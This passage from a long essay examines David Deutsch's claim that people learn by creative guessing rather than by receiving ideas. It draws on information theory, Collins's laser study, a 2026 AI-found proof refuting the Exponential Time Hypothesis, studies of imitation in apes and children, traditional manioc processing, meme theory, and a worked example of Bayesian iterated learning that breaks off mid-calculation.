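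Comparing a text to DNA and a reader's understanding to the new cell supports only part of Deutsch's claim. It suggests that learners must build what they learn, but not that they must guess. A cell follows its recipe mechanically, without guessing, in steps too simple to need any knowledge of the whole. If readers worked like cells, they would build their understanding anew each time without doing anything creative. Computers come close to this. A program copied onto a second machine of the same kind works at once, and so do the weights of a neural network. Deutsch's definitions of information and knowledge don't show that human readers have to guess, so he needs his separate argument from the ambiguity of words.

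### How much the receiver supplies

In an old joke, prisoners have heard one another's jokes so often that they have numbered them. When someone calls out "Five!", everybody laughs. If there are eight jokes on the list, the number carries three bits, enough to pick out one of them. A new prisoner who hears "Five!" receives the same three bits but has no idea what is funny. Somebody has to tell him the joke in full. If it is 300 letters long, that takes 2,400 bits in ordinary computer text. It could take far fewer, because English is very predictable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that it carries about one bit per letter. But only someone who knows English can make use of that predictability, and a prisoner who doesn't would need a good deal of the language as well as the joke.

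The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave a general measure for this in the 1960s. The conditional description length *K*(*x*|*y*) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints *x* given *y* as input. Let *x* be the fifth joke. If *y* is the numbered list, *K*(*x*|*y*) is about three bits, plus a small fixed overhead for the instruction to look it up. If *y* is unrelated to the joke, *K*(*x*|*y*) is about as large as *K*(*x*), the length of the shortest program that prints the joke without any input. The choice of programming language changes these figures by at most a constant, and no general procedure can calculate them exactly.

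This measure helps both sides. It supports Deutsch because the amount of information in a lesson depends on what the pupil already knows. The same sentence may complete an idea for one pupil and be noise to another. But a defender of transmission has a good reply: *K*(*x*|*y*) is finite however little the receiver knows, so a long enough message will work, provided that the receiver has some fixed way of decoding it. On this view, an idea that the pupil lacks only needs a longer message.

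The obvious answer is that a teacher cannot see what the pupil already has in mind, and so cannot know which message to send. That is less of an obstacle than it looks. David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved in 1973 that, in a wide range of cases, a sender who doesn't know what the receiver has can keep the message as short as one who does. Suppose the code for a door is 101. The tenant half remembers it as 100 and is sure that she has at most one digit wrong. The caretaker knows the code but not what she remembers. They have agreed on four messages, each of which stands for a code and its exact opposite:

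- 000 or 111
- 001 or 110
- 010 or 101
- 011 or 100

He sends the third, which takes two bits instead of three. The tenant reasons that 010 differs from her memory in two places, so the code must be 101. The method works for every code and every such memory because the two codes in a pair differ in all three digits, so only one of them can be within one digit of what she remembers.

The caretaker's message ruled out three of the four codes that the tenant's memory had left open (100, 000, 110 and 101), but it did not contain the code itself. This is much like a lesson as Popper described it, and it shows how little creativity such a lesson may require, since a machine could list the four candidates and cross off three. Information theory therefore leaves room for guessing and correcting, the middle reading of Deutsch's claim, but does not support the strong reading. The tenant also knew exactly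 what kind of thing she was looking for and how wrong she could be, while pupils meeting a new idea usually know neither.

### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, studied what happens when capable readers have a text and want the ability it describes. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which runs on carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure and fires the electric discharge across the beam. It was cheap and powerful, and other laboratories wanted one. Collins interviewed scientists in Britain and North America who were trying to build one, and published the results as "The TEA Set" in 1974.

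Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Everyone who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one. Talking to a go-between who knew the literature but had never built a laser did not help, and even contact with a successful builder was sometimes not enough. Collins concluded that the papers lacked tacit knowledge, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know how to do but cannot put into words. He also concluded that scientists acquire this knowledge by spending time with those who have it.

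The study shows clearly that scientists can receive a perfect copy of a paper without gaining the ability to build a working laser. It is weaker evidence that the missing part could not have been written down. Some of the laboratories were rivals, and scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully without telling them everything. The builders also did not always recognise what mattered. Collins later described how the laser would not work unless one electrical lead was short enough, which people with working lasers did not know at the time. A circuit diagram shows which parts a lead connects, but not how long the lead should be. Once somebody had noticed the problem, a single sentence could deal with it. To that extent, the papers failed because they were incomplete, and a longer message would have worked.

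Collins and Deutsch would also explain the successes differently. Collins thinks the skill passes from person to person through contact, much as an accent does. Deutsch would say that a visitor to a working laser gets many more clues than a reader and can check more guesses against them. The laser study doesn't show who is right, because both explanations imply that visitors will do better than readers.

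### A proof that arrived before anyone understood it

Mathematics seems a better place to look for pure transmission, since a complete proof contains everything that its validity depends on. A case from October 2026 comes close to a controlled test. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas made up of many conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for the formula's *n* variables satisfies all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no method can do fundamentally better, because every algorithm needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Researchers then used the hypothesis to derive the difficulty of many other problems.

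On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis, and published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's model had found another refutation ten days earlier. According to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model reached the core algorithm with no human input while producing 14 million tokens (the word fragments that such models write in). The paper's web page labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Sixty years earlier, Popper had to imagine a computer printing mathematics that no human had read or grasped.

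Anyone with an internet connection could download an exact copy of OpenAI's proof within seconds, and had good reason to believe it. Yet by 28 October two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted another, simpler proof with weaker bounds. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow advises readers who want to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's paper. Fortnow was already confident that the hypothesis had been refuted, although he had not verified the original proof himself.

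The proof also had consequences that people with a copy did not know. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in the original paper to calculate a figure it does not give: how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything more than try every possibility. For the version with the best bound, the formula needs at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, so the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input that fits into a computer. Szeider also read the Lean statement and confirmed that it expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody still has to understand the statement to know what has been proved.

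Conditional description length can't measure what these people were doing. A short program can go through all possible strings of symbols in order, have Lean check each one, and stop at the first valid proof of a given theorem. If a proof exists, the program will find one. So for someone who already has the statement of a theorem, the shortest description of some proof of it is only a few lines long, even if the search would take billions of years. *K* measures the length of the instructions, not the work of carrying them out. By that measure, O'Donnell's paper, the one Fortnow recommended, added almost nothing.

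The rush to simplify fits the transmission view about as well as it fits Deutsch's, since a defender of transmission can say that O'Donnell simply wrote a better text and his readers then absorbed it. A single reader's experience is better evidence. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes receiving an AI proof of one of his favourite open problems. The proof starts where his own 2016 paper stopped, so he was about as well prepared for it as anyone could be. He presumes it is correct, since there is a Lean version, but writes that "it will take me some time to digest it".

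One of Fortnow's experiences is harder to explain if digesting only means decoding, a slow version of what the telegraph clerk does. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls that in 1985, as a new graduate student, he worked through a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad for his adviser, Michael Sipser. After many hours he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind them. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote their own proof, which happened to use Kolmogorov's measure.

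By 1985 Fortnow had interpreted the text about as thoroughly as anyone can, but he still didn't grasp why the proof worked. So understanding a proof takes more than the weak reading allows. He came to understand it by constructing a proof himself, as Deutsch would predict. But this is one man's memory of events four decades ago, and he also had a better clue the second time, because he and Laplante built on a new proof by Alexander Razborov. In the same post, Fortnow mentions results that he relies on despite having given up on fully understanding them, even after hearing the authors lecture on them.

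Some of his colleagues now want universities to test for the difference. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes hiring guidelines from a group of theorists who worry that AI makes papers easy to produce. They propose to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to examine more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands them. Until recently, writing a correct proof was fairly good evidence of understanding it.

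### Is this what people mean by knowledge?

Philosophers have traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief, but Deutsch's definition requires none of the three. Molnar accepts that it therefore covers jokes and songs, and even lasting ideas that are false and harmful, such as misogyny. A joke that people keep retelling embodies something about what people find funny. Molnar also points out that a rule of thumb may outlast a more accurate one because it rhymes. In ordinary speech, we would say that the person with the more accurate rule knows more.

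The definition also seems to leave out things people plainly know. A woman knows where she parked this morning, but she will have forgotten by the weekend, and nothing about that information leads anyone to preserve it.

Popper's unread logarithm tables are awkward for Deutsch too. If a figure that nobody will ever look up contains a misprint, the wrong digit will last as long as the correct digits around it, because the paper preserves them all equally. It is hard to see how the correct ones are causing themselves to remain. Deutsch can reply that he means a tendency, which would appear in a suitable environment. If navigators used the tables, for example, they would sooner or later find the misprint and correct it. This is a fair reply, but much then depends on which environments count as suitable, since the rules for casting horoscopes keep themselves in existence very well among astrologers.

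Deutsch defines knowledge this broadly because he wants a term that physics can use for genes and scientific theories alike, without mentioning minds. Popper, too, thought that the meaning of the word "knowledge" was unimportant so long as we keep its different senses apart. We need to keep them apart here, because in Deutsch's physical sense printers transmit knowledge every day, and so does the boy who recites a page about the Moon that he can't understand, if someone who knows the language is listening. Deutsch's claim about learning can therefore only be about understanding, which means grasping why something is so well enough to use the explanation, vary it and find fault with it. Fortnow lacked that understanding when Sipser asked for it, even though he had copied Håstad's proof into his head step by step.

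## Can people copy a skill without understanding it?

Deutsch thinks nobody could learn a craft the way a boy can memorise a page in a language he doesn't speak. In his 2019 essay, he writes that it is "impossible to imitate novel complex behaviors", such as making clothes and campfires, without understanding what the parts of the behaviour are for. Experiments could disprove this claim, but not the argument from ambiguity.

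Knowing what a step is for takes less understanding than knowing why it works. Someone who makes fire by rubbing wood may know that the groove collects the hot dust, and know nothing about oxygen. Deutsch's sentence requires only that they know what the groove is for. Much of the evidence against him concerns whether people know why a step works. That evidence doesn't contradict his sentence, but it does bear on his wider view that people learn by guessing explanations.

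### Parrots, apes and people

A parrot living in a lecture hall might learn to repeat some of the lecturer's sentences. There are infinitely many ways to imitate a lecturer, but the parrot doesn't have to choose among them, because it is born with a tendency to copy distinctive sounds and ignore other details, such as how the lecturer holds the chalk.

Deutsch thinks apes avoid the problem in much the same way. In *The Evolution of Creativity*, chapter 16 of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that an ape already knows, without words, the meaning of every action it can copy. When it sees another ape pick up a stone, it recognises the action as picking up, whichever hand the other ape used. It only has to learn which familiar actions go together, and it does so "by statistical analysis", without discovering how one action helps the next.

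This idea comes from Richard Byrne, a primatologist at the University of St Andrews, who called it behaviour parsing. His best-known example is how mountain gorillas in Rwanda eat a nettle with a very painful sting. *An Experimental Study of Nettle Feeding in Captive Gorillas* (Tennie, Hedwig and colleagues, 2008) lists the six steps they follow. A gorilla pulls the plant within reach, strips the leaves up the stem into a bunch, tears off the leaf stalks, picks out any debris, folds the leaves over its thumb so that the worst stings are on the inside, and puts the parcel in its mouth. A young gorilla sees this many times. Some movements occur every time and in the same order, others occur only sometimes, and cleaning happens only when there is debris to remove. On Byrne's account, the young gorilla could work out the procedure from these regularities without realising that the folding has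 anything to do with stings.

Deutsch cites Byrne to support his remark that mindless copying is drastically limited in complexity. But the abstract of Byrne's *Imitation as behaviour parsing* (2003) comes close to the opposite conclusion, that "imitation of complex, novel behaviour may not require mentalizing" (working out what others have in mind). Eating nettles is simpler than making fire, but Deutsch has no measure of complexity to show the limit of mindless copying.

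Gorillas may not copy the recipe at all. Tennie and colleagues gave European nettles, which sting less, to 12 captive gorillas. One of them, Mutasi, had lived all her life in Stuttgart Zoo and had never encountered a nettle. She sometimes gathered, processed and ate the nettles in the same overall sequence, though she mostly skipped the processing. The researchers concluded that the sequence comes mainly from inborn dispositions and each animal's own experience with the plant. Byrne and his colleagues later compared wild mountain gorillas in Rwanda with captive lowland gorillas in England and found that the two groups deal with the stings in consistently different ways. Byrne took this as evidence that gorillas do copy each other.

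Other evidence from apes supports Deutsch. In *Able-Bodied Wild Chimpanzees Imitate a Motor Procedure Used by a Disabled Individual* (2010), Catherine Hobaiter and Byrne point out that apes in imitation experiments mostly reuse actions they can already perform. In the only study of ape gestures that could trace the animal's repertoire back over many years, every gesture it seemed to have newly copied turned out to be one it had used before. Hobaiter and Byrne also report an exception, in which healthy wild chimpanzees took up a way of scratching with a vine from a chimpanzee with disabled hands.

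According to Deutsch, people differ from both parrots and apes. He writes that humans "do not especially copy any behaviour", in a passage from the same chapter quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2025). He says they try to explain what other people are doing, and if they end up behaving alike, it is because they have rediscovered the same idea. An experiment by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2009) fits this view well. They gave chains of people a simple construction task and found that the results improved just as much when people saw only their predecessors' finished work as when they could watch their predecessors at work.

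Deutsch's argument fits dancing and facial expressions less well, because people want to reproduce the movement itself. To copy someone raising their eyebrows, a child must know which muscles to use, though she can't see her own eyebrows. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at the University of Oxford, thinks children learn this by association. Adults often imitate babies, so a baby repeatedly sees a movement while making it and learns to link the two. Experimenters can change the link. When people watch someone move an index finger, the muscles of their own index finger normally become active. After training in which they moved their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, the muscles of their little finger responded more strongly.

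Deutsch attributes mindless copying to inborn mechanisms such as mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. If Heyes is right, much of this copying is learned by association, which is neither inborn nor creative. Deutsch's account doesn't allow for that, though it may matter only for gestures. Association could teach a child to raise her eyebrows, but it is less clear that it could teach her to make a shoe.

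### Did creativity evolve for learning?

This contrast with apes underlies Deutsch's view that people first used creativity to learn what others already knew, because prehistoric progress was too slow for inventiveness to have been an advantage. In a passage that brettworks quotes, he adds a second puzzle about how complex memes can exist when nobody can see the rules they consist of. His answer to both puzzles is that "replicating memes unchanged is the function for which creativity evolved".

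In the 2019 essay, Deutsch also argues that if our ancestors had commonly used thought for anything except imitation, they would have made some inventions by accident, those would have led to others, and progress would have been explosive. Instead, there were hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis.

This argument relies too heavily on what lasted as evidence of what people did. A hunter who works out where a wounded antelope has gone has solved a new problem, and so has a man who outwits a rival. Neither solution leaves anything for archaeologists to find, or necessarily anything for others to build on, but both may help the person have more children. Some biologists think the demands of social life drove the growth of the human brain. Deutsch also believes that prehistoric societies suppressed new ideas, and says that children must have been full of them. If so, we would see a lack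 of progress even if people often invented things.

Susan Blackmore, a British psychologist, agrees with Deutsch that brains evolved to acquire memes, but thinks that imitation came first. In *Evolution and Memes* (2001), she defines memes as information that people copy by imitation, and argues that once our ancestors could imitate, memes began to shape their genes. *The meme's eye view* explains that the best imitators picked up the most useful skills, and so did better than others. Everyone else then benefited from copying them, and perhaps from mating with them, so the genes for being good at imitation spread. But people who copied a successful hunter's methods might also copy his head-dress and his songs. Through this process, which Blackmore calls memetic drive, popular memes changed which genes did well and produced a large brain that is good at copying whatever was spreading at the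 time, including language.

Blackmore also reverses Deutsch's account of creativity. In *Memes, minds and imagination*, she argues that human creativity is the result of memes that varied and competed once there were imitators to spread them. Deutsch argues that complex memes could not have existed until people were creative enough to work them out.

Blackmore's example of a pumpkin soup recipe supports Deutsch's case. The soup's inventor can pass the recipe to friends by demonstrating it, writing it down or explaining it over the phone. A friend can also, with difficulty, work it out by tasting the soup. Blackmore counts all of these as ways of passing on the recipe, but the friend who works from the taste has no recipe to copy, so she has to guess one and try it. Deutsch would say that a friend who watches a demonstration is also guessing, with better clues. Blackmore says that people imitate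 selectively, so she needs to explain how they decide which parts of a performance to reproduce. Deutsch has an account of this, though it depends on a creative process that he can't explain.

### What infants do with a failed attempt

In 1995 the American psychologist Andrew Meltzoff reported an experiment with 40 infants, aged 18 months, and five toys. Some of the infants watched an adult try and fail to do something with each toy. For example, he tried to pull a toy dumbbell apart, but his hand slipped off one end and then off the other. Infants who had seen only failures performed about four of the five intended acts, roughly as many as infants who had seen the adult succeed. Those in the control groups performed about one. The infants who had seen only failures had never seen the dumbbell come apart, so they can't have been copying that.

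In a second experiment, 60 infants saw either a person or a mechanical device make the same slipping movements. Sixty per cent of those who watched the person then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 per cent of those who watched the device. The infants seem to have used the person's movements as a clue to what he was trying to do, as Deutsch would expect. Chi-Tai Huang, Heyes and Tony Charman (2002) proposed a simpler explanation, that the movements draw attention to the parts that matter and infants can then see from the toy what to do with them. The result with the device counts against this, unless the strange machine distracted the infants.

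György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002) tested whether infants copy an odd way of doing something. A woman who said she was cold wrapped herself in a blanket, then switched on a light by pressing it with her forehead. Some of the 14-month-olds saw her do this while holding the blanket with both hands, and others saw her do it with her hands free on the table. A week later, nine of the 13 infants who had seen her hands free pressed the light with their own foreheads. Only three of the 14 who had seen her hands occupied did so. The infants seem to have reasoned that a woman with free hands must have had a reason to use her head.

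Bekkering later supported an explanation that credits infants with less understanding. In 2011, he, Markus Paulus and others argued that an infant has to lean on the table with both hands to get her forehead down to the light. The woman with free hands also leaned on the table this way, so her movement was easier for an infant to match.

Chimpanzees raise a further difficulty. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, a 2023 review, describes a version of the test in which chimpanzees also copied the odd method only when the demonstrator's hands were free. If such selective copying shows that infants guess at purposes, it shows that chimpanzees do too, and Deutsch has drawn the line between apes and people in the wrong place. If the chimpanzees' copying has a simpler explanation, that explanation may well apply to the infants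 too. Meltzoff's experiments are therefore the better evidence for Deutsch's view.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top, then put it through an opening in the front to pull out the reward. The first step achieved nothing because a barrier inside blocked the stick. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees and the children copied both steps. When it was transparent and they could see the barrier, the chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless step, but the children kept doing it.

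Here the apes seem to be thinking about what the steps are for, while the children copy them blindly. Psychologists call such copying overimitation, and Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007) tried to prevent it. They trained children aged three to five to point out the unnecessary parts of what an adult did, and praised them for getting it right. The children then watched an adult open some puzzle boxes with useless steps included. They still copied many of those steps, even when they thought the experiment was over and even after a warning to do only what was necessary. Children who had not seen the adult rarely performed the useless steps.

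Lyons and his colleagues thought that when children see an adult act deliberately on an unfamiliar object, they automatically take everything the adult does to be part of how the object works. Other psychologists think children take the useless steps to be the proper way of doing things, and have found that children sometimes protest when a puppet leaves one out. On either view, the child is not copying blindly but has an idea of what the step is for, which is consistent with Deutsch's claim.

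The evidence fits less well with the middle reading of Deutsch's claim, that a learner guesses an idea and corrects the guess. The children guessed, but many ignored what was wrong with their guess even though they could see it through a transparent box. They might have corrected it with more time, or if they had lost something by doing the useless step.

These results count most clearly against the strong reading, which holds that learning from others is the same process as discovery. Children who explore a box alone don't conclude that it needs a useless poke. They conclude this only by assuming that an adult's deliberate act must matter, an assumption suited to learning from people. Kepler could not have used it to work out the orbit of Mars, because a planet's motion is not a deliberate act. Deutsch could answer that "this adult knows what she is doing" is a conjecture like any other,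 and usually a good one. But if so, a plain warning should have made most of the children doubt it.

### Faster wheels without better theories

In the best-known experiment on technology without understanding, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) gave students in Lille a wheel that rolled slowly down a one-metre track. The students tried to make it go faster by moving a weight on each of its four spokes to one of 12 positions. There are two ways to do that. Moving all the weights towards the hub makes the wheel easier to spin, and placing them unevenly can give it a better start.

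Each student had five attempts, then passed on the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. Across 14 such chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour among the first students to 145.7 among the fifth. That cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25, and the fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23. The students' understanding of the wheels did not improve. When they were tested on which wheel would win in each of ten pairs, the first students averaged 4.6 out of ten and the fifth 4.5. Guessing would have scored about 3.3, because they could also answer that there would be no difference.

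In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory. This made little difference to the wheels' speed, but it changed what people looked at. Those who inherited a theory about how easily the wheel spins built mostly balanced wheels. They did better than others on questions about spin and worse on questions about balance, because they had rarely seen how an unbalanced wheel behaves. This illustrates Popper's searchlight theory, which holds that our expectations guide what we observe.

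François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding did improve along with the wheels. They attribute this to technical reasoning, a wordless grasp of how physical objects behave that people can apply across situations. They think seeing other people's solutions gives a person ideas, but she needs technical reasoning to use them. Their test left out the original's "no difference" answer, so the scores are not directly comparable.

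Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) were the third team to run the wheel experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, they report the same general pattern of speeds as in the two earlier versions. They also found that in all three experiments a student's first attempt was often slower than the wheels she had inherited, which suggests that people began by trying something of their own. They argue that the task shows what people do, but not how they think.

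A simpler reason the wheel doesn't refute Deutsch's sentence is that the task hardly involves imitation. Each student saw settings on a screen as four numbers between 1 and 12, and anybody who can move a slider can reproduce any of the 20,736 possible wheels exactly. The experimenters had removed the ambiguity that Deutsch thinks makes learning hard. The students used those numbers in trial and error: they tried a setting, timed the wheel and kept what worked. This supports the middle reading, if a guess can be as modest as "try this one further in", but it counts against Deutsch's tendency to treat every useful guess as a guess at an explanation.

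### Manioc

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard University, describes a case outside the laboratory in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter manioc, or cassava, is a staple in parts of the Amazon, but its roots release cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide would slowly damage people's nerves and thyroid glands over years.

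Suppose a woman tested the recipe by leaving out the slowest steps. She would save hours of work every day, the food would taste fine and her family would seem well. Henrich concludes that she does better to copy the recipe faithfully than to trust her own reasoning. This is a more serious challenge to Deutsch than the wheel, because here sensible-looking criticism of the recipe would do harm. She also couldn't easily recover the missing steps by studying the finished flour. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study of basket-making, points out that people can often work out how someone made a simple object, but that this becomes implausible when they can't see how the object works.

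*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* replies that a technique people copy without its reasons is safe only while conditions stay the same. When conditions change, somebody has to know why the technique worked to be able to adapt it. Something like this happened in northern Mozambique in 1981. Drought destroyed most crops except bitter manioc, hungry families cut short the processing that removes its cyanide, and more than a thousand people developed a lasting paralysis of the legs. Knowing about the cyanide might have helped some of them, though they had little else to eat.

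People probably understand some parts of most traditional skills and not others. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) questioned Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania about the mechanics of their bows and found that the men understood some of the design well and other parts poorly. Similarly, a girl learning to prepare manioc knows that grating breaks up the root and that washing separates the starch, but she may know only that waiting two days is customary, not what it is for. If knowing the custom counts as understanding the step, no experiment could refute Deutsch's sentence. Otherwise the sentence is false, at least for single steps in a recipe whose other steps make sense to the learner.

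The strong reading fails for such steps too, since someone who worked out a recipe alone would have no custom to follow. But the girl still has to guess which of her mother's actions are part of preparing manioc, because her mother also hums, sits facing the door and grates with her left hand.

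## How do ideas last for generations if every learner rebuilds them?

A girl learning to prepare manioc has to guess which of her mother's actions are part of the task. She will get a few of them slightly wrong, and her own daughter will learn from her version. If each generation kept 95 per cent of a tradition and the losses added up, less than a tenth of it would remain after 50 generations. Some traditions do far better. English "three", Latin *tres* and Sanskrit *trayas* descend from a single word that people used about 5,000 years ago or earlier, and for most of that time children could learn it only by hearing someone say it.

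Deutsch raised this difficulty in his 1994 essay. He wrote that two minds rarely if ever hold exactly the same idea, so people pass on variants of an idea, and that it might seem a miracle that any meme is passed on unchanged more than once. The zoologist Richard Dawkins, the anthropologist Dan Sperber and Deutsch each have an explanation of how this happens.

### Folding a paper boat

In his foreword to Blackmore's *The Meme Machine* (1999), Dawkins, who coined the word "meme" in 1976, answered the objection that people copy each other too inaccurately for memes to evolve as genes do. He used a story that he also told in Time's *The Selfish Meme*. When he was about nine, his father taught him to fold a square of paper into a Chinese junk. He took the skill back to school, where it spread quickly. His father had learned it during a similar craze at the same school a quarter of a century earlier.

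Dawkins then imagined two chains of 20 children. In the first, one child draws a picture of a junk, and each later child copies the previous child's drawing. The last drawing will probably look nothing like a junk. In the second chain, each child shows the next how to fold a paper junk. If someone forgets a step, the chain breaks. Otherwise, the twentieth boat will be about as good as the first. If a clumsy boy folds the corners of the paper so that they miss the centre by a few millimetres, the girl watching him doesn't copy the gap. She assumes that he meant to fold them to the centre, and does so herself. Copying the instructions therefore removes most of the slips that copying a product would pass on.

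The Marginalian (2013) quotes a passage from Dawkins's memoir about a goodnight prayer that was not preserved by copying. The boys in his school dormitory took turns saying it, though none of them had seen it written down or understood it. They copied the words from each other, and the prayer gradually turned into nonsense. Dawkins thinks this wouldn't have happened if they had understood it, because the meaning would have had a "normalizing" effect, like the proofreading of DNA.

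In both stories, the errors disappear only when learners work out what somebody was trying to do or say. This supports Deutsch, since it suggests that guessing at the idea behind the behaviour makes a tradition more accurate. But errors can also be removed without understanding. For some 3,000 years Indian priests have handed down the hymns of the Rigveda by heart with remarkable accuracy, including words whose meaning they had lost. Pupils learn to recite the words in several fixed patterns, for instance in overlapping pairs and then forwards and backwards, so comparing the versions reveals a slip in any one of them.

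### Does anyone copy the instructions?

Sperber objected that the children in the second chain don't copy instructions either, because nobody can see an instruction. They see hands and paper. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he set three conditions for one thing, B, to be a true replica of another, A:

1. A must help to cause B.
2. B must resemble A in the respects that matter.
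3. B must get from A the information that makes it resemble A.

A photocopy meets all three conditions, but laughter meets only the first two. One person's laugh can set off another's, and the two laughs are alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh. Sperber thinks much of culture is more like laughter than like photocopying. The girl with the paper learns to "fold to the centre" partly by watching the boy's hands and partly from already knowing that people who fold paper usually aim for corners, edges and centres.

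He therefore argues that traditions last because of what learners have in common. Suppose someone telling *Little Red Riding Hood* has the hunter rescue the girl from the wolf's belly but forgets about the grandmother. Many listeners will add the grandmother's rescue when they retell the story. Every teller words the story differently, and many leave things out, but their changes tend towards the same few versions, which Sperber calls attractors.

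Sperber and Deutsch agree that a learner has to infer the idea, but they disagree about which ideas survive this process. If shared inclinations alone determined which ideas survived, people would keep only what they find natural, and Newton's first law seems unnatural to most beginners. According to the law, an object keeps moving in a straight line at the same speed unless a force acts on it, whereas in everyday life things slow down and stop. Yet the law has lasted for more than three centuries. Sperber can reply that schools and books preserve it, but someone would still have to explain why people go to such trouble for this law.

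### Ideas that withstand criticism and ideas that prevent it

Deutsch argues that for an idea to last, two things must happen in every generation. Its holder must behave in a way that leads someone else to form it, and the new holder must then act on it rather than on any of the variants they think up, because people act on only a few of their ideas. New holders differ in what they want, and nobody can predict their objections. Deutsch thinks there are two ways an idea can keep meeting these conditions.

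One way an idea can last is by being true and useful, and deep enough to stay useful when people's aims change. Deutsch calls such ideas rational memes, because people keep them even after looking for faults in them. His example is Newton's mechanics. Newton wrote in Latin with his own notation. Later physicists rebuilt the theory around other concepts, such as Laplace's gravitational potential, and each generation of teachers has taught it in a different order with different examples. Since neither the wording nor the lessons have lasted, Deutsch concludes that only the knowledge has.

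Other ideas last by making people unable to criticise them. Deutsch calls these anti-rational memes. Suppose children who fear a certain hobgoblin grow up to frighten their own children with it. The story will last although there is no hobgoblin, and it will last best if the monster matches what children fear. Nobody has to design it, because parents tell many versions and their children grow up to repeat the ones that frightened them in the right way. Deutsch also mentions parents who no longer believe in their religion but still give their children a religious education.

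Deutsch argues that where anti-rational memes dominate, they produce a static society, in which people die under much the same customs and technology they were born under. To stay static, a society has to prevent people from having new ideas, mainly through the way it raises children. Punishing dissenters isn't enough, because a new idea that people like is very hard to get rid of. In his example, people who understand that a fruit is poisonous will sooner or later think of feeding it to an enemy, or find that a small dose is pleasant or cures something, and each discovery changes the society. So static societies hand down even useful truths as taboos, without the reasons, and nobody improves on them. He thinks the modern West is the only long-lived dynamic society, and that Galileo and Newton probably made the change irreversible. He also thinks the West still has many anti-rational customs,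 especially in marriage and child-rearing.

Deutsch's claim that stable societies disable their children's creativity seems to conflict with his own theory of learning. If it takes creativity to acquire a meme, a society that destroyed its children's creativity would have nobody able to learn its customs. Deutsch answers that children can still work out what a custom requires, but lose the ability not to follow it. That is possible, but his main evidence that children are damaged in this way is the stability he wants to explain.

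Within a few decades in the eleventh century, people in Song China began to use government paper money, invented movable type and wrote down formulas for gunpowder. This counts against Deutsch's claim that no society except ours has ever changed fast enough for its members to notice. Nor does every unexamined custom show that someone has disabled people's critical faculties. A woman who follows the manioc recipe exactly may be able to criticise it but sensibly unwilling to risk her family's health on being right. People say the word "three" because everyone around them does. It hardly fits either of Deutsch's types, since it contains no deep truth and doesn't stop anyone thinking.

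### A chain that forgets its first teacher

A mathematical result closely parallels Sperber's view that what people's minds have in common determines which ideas last. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied iterated learning, in which people form a chain and each learns from the previous person's examples, then provides examples for the next. All the learners start with the same prior. Each updates it on the examples she receives, then adopts one idea at random, with the probabilities given by her updated beliefs. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain gets longer, the chance that a learner holds a particular idea approaches that idea's prior probability, whatever the first teacher believed.

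Suppose a certain fruit tastes best either red (idea A) or yellow (idea B). Most fruits people know taste best red, so every learner starts by giving A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. She then watches the previous person in the chain pick one fruit. Nine times out of ten, people pick the colour they believe is best. The first person in the chain believes B.

The learner's updated probability for B depends on the colour she sees:

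- Yellow: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.692
- Red: (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 = 0.027

Her chance of ending up with B therefore depends on what the person she watches believes:

- If that person believes B: 0.9 × 0.692 + 0.1 × 0.027 = 0.626
- If that person believes A: 0.1 × 0.692 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 0.094

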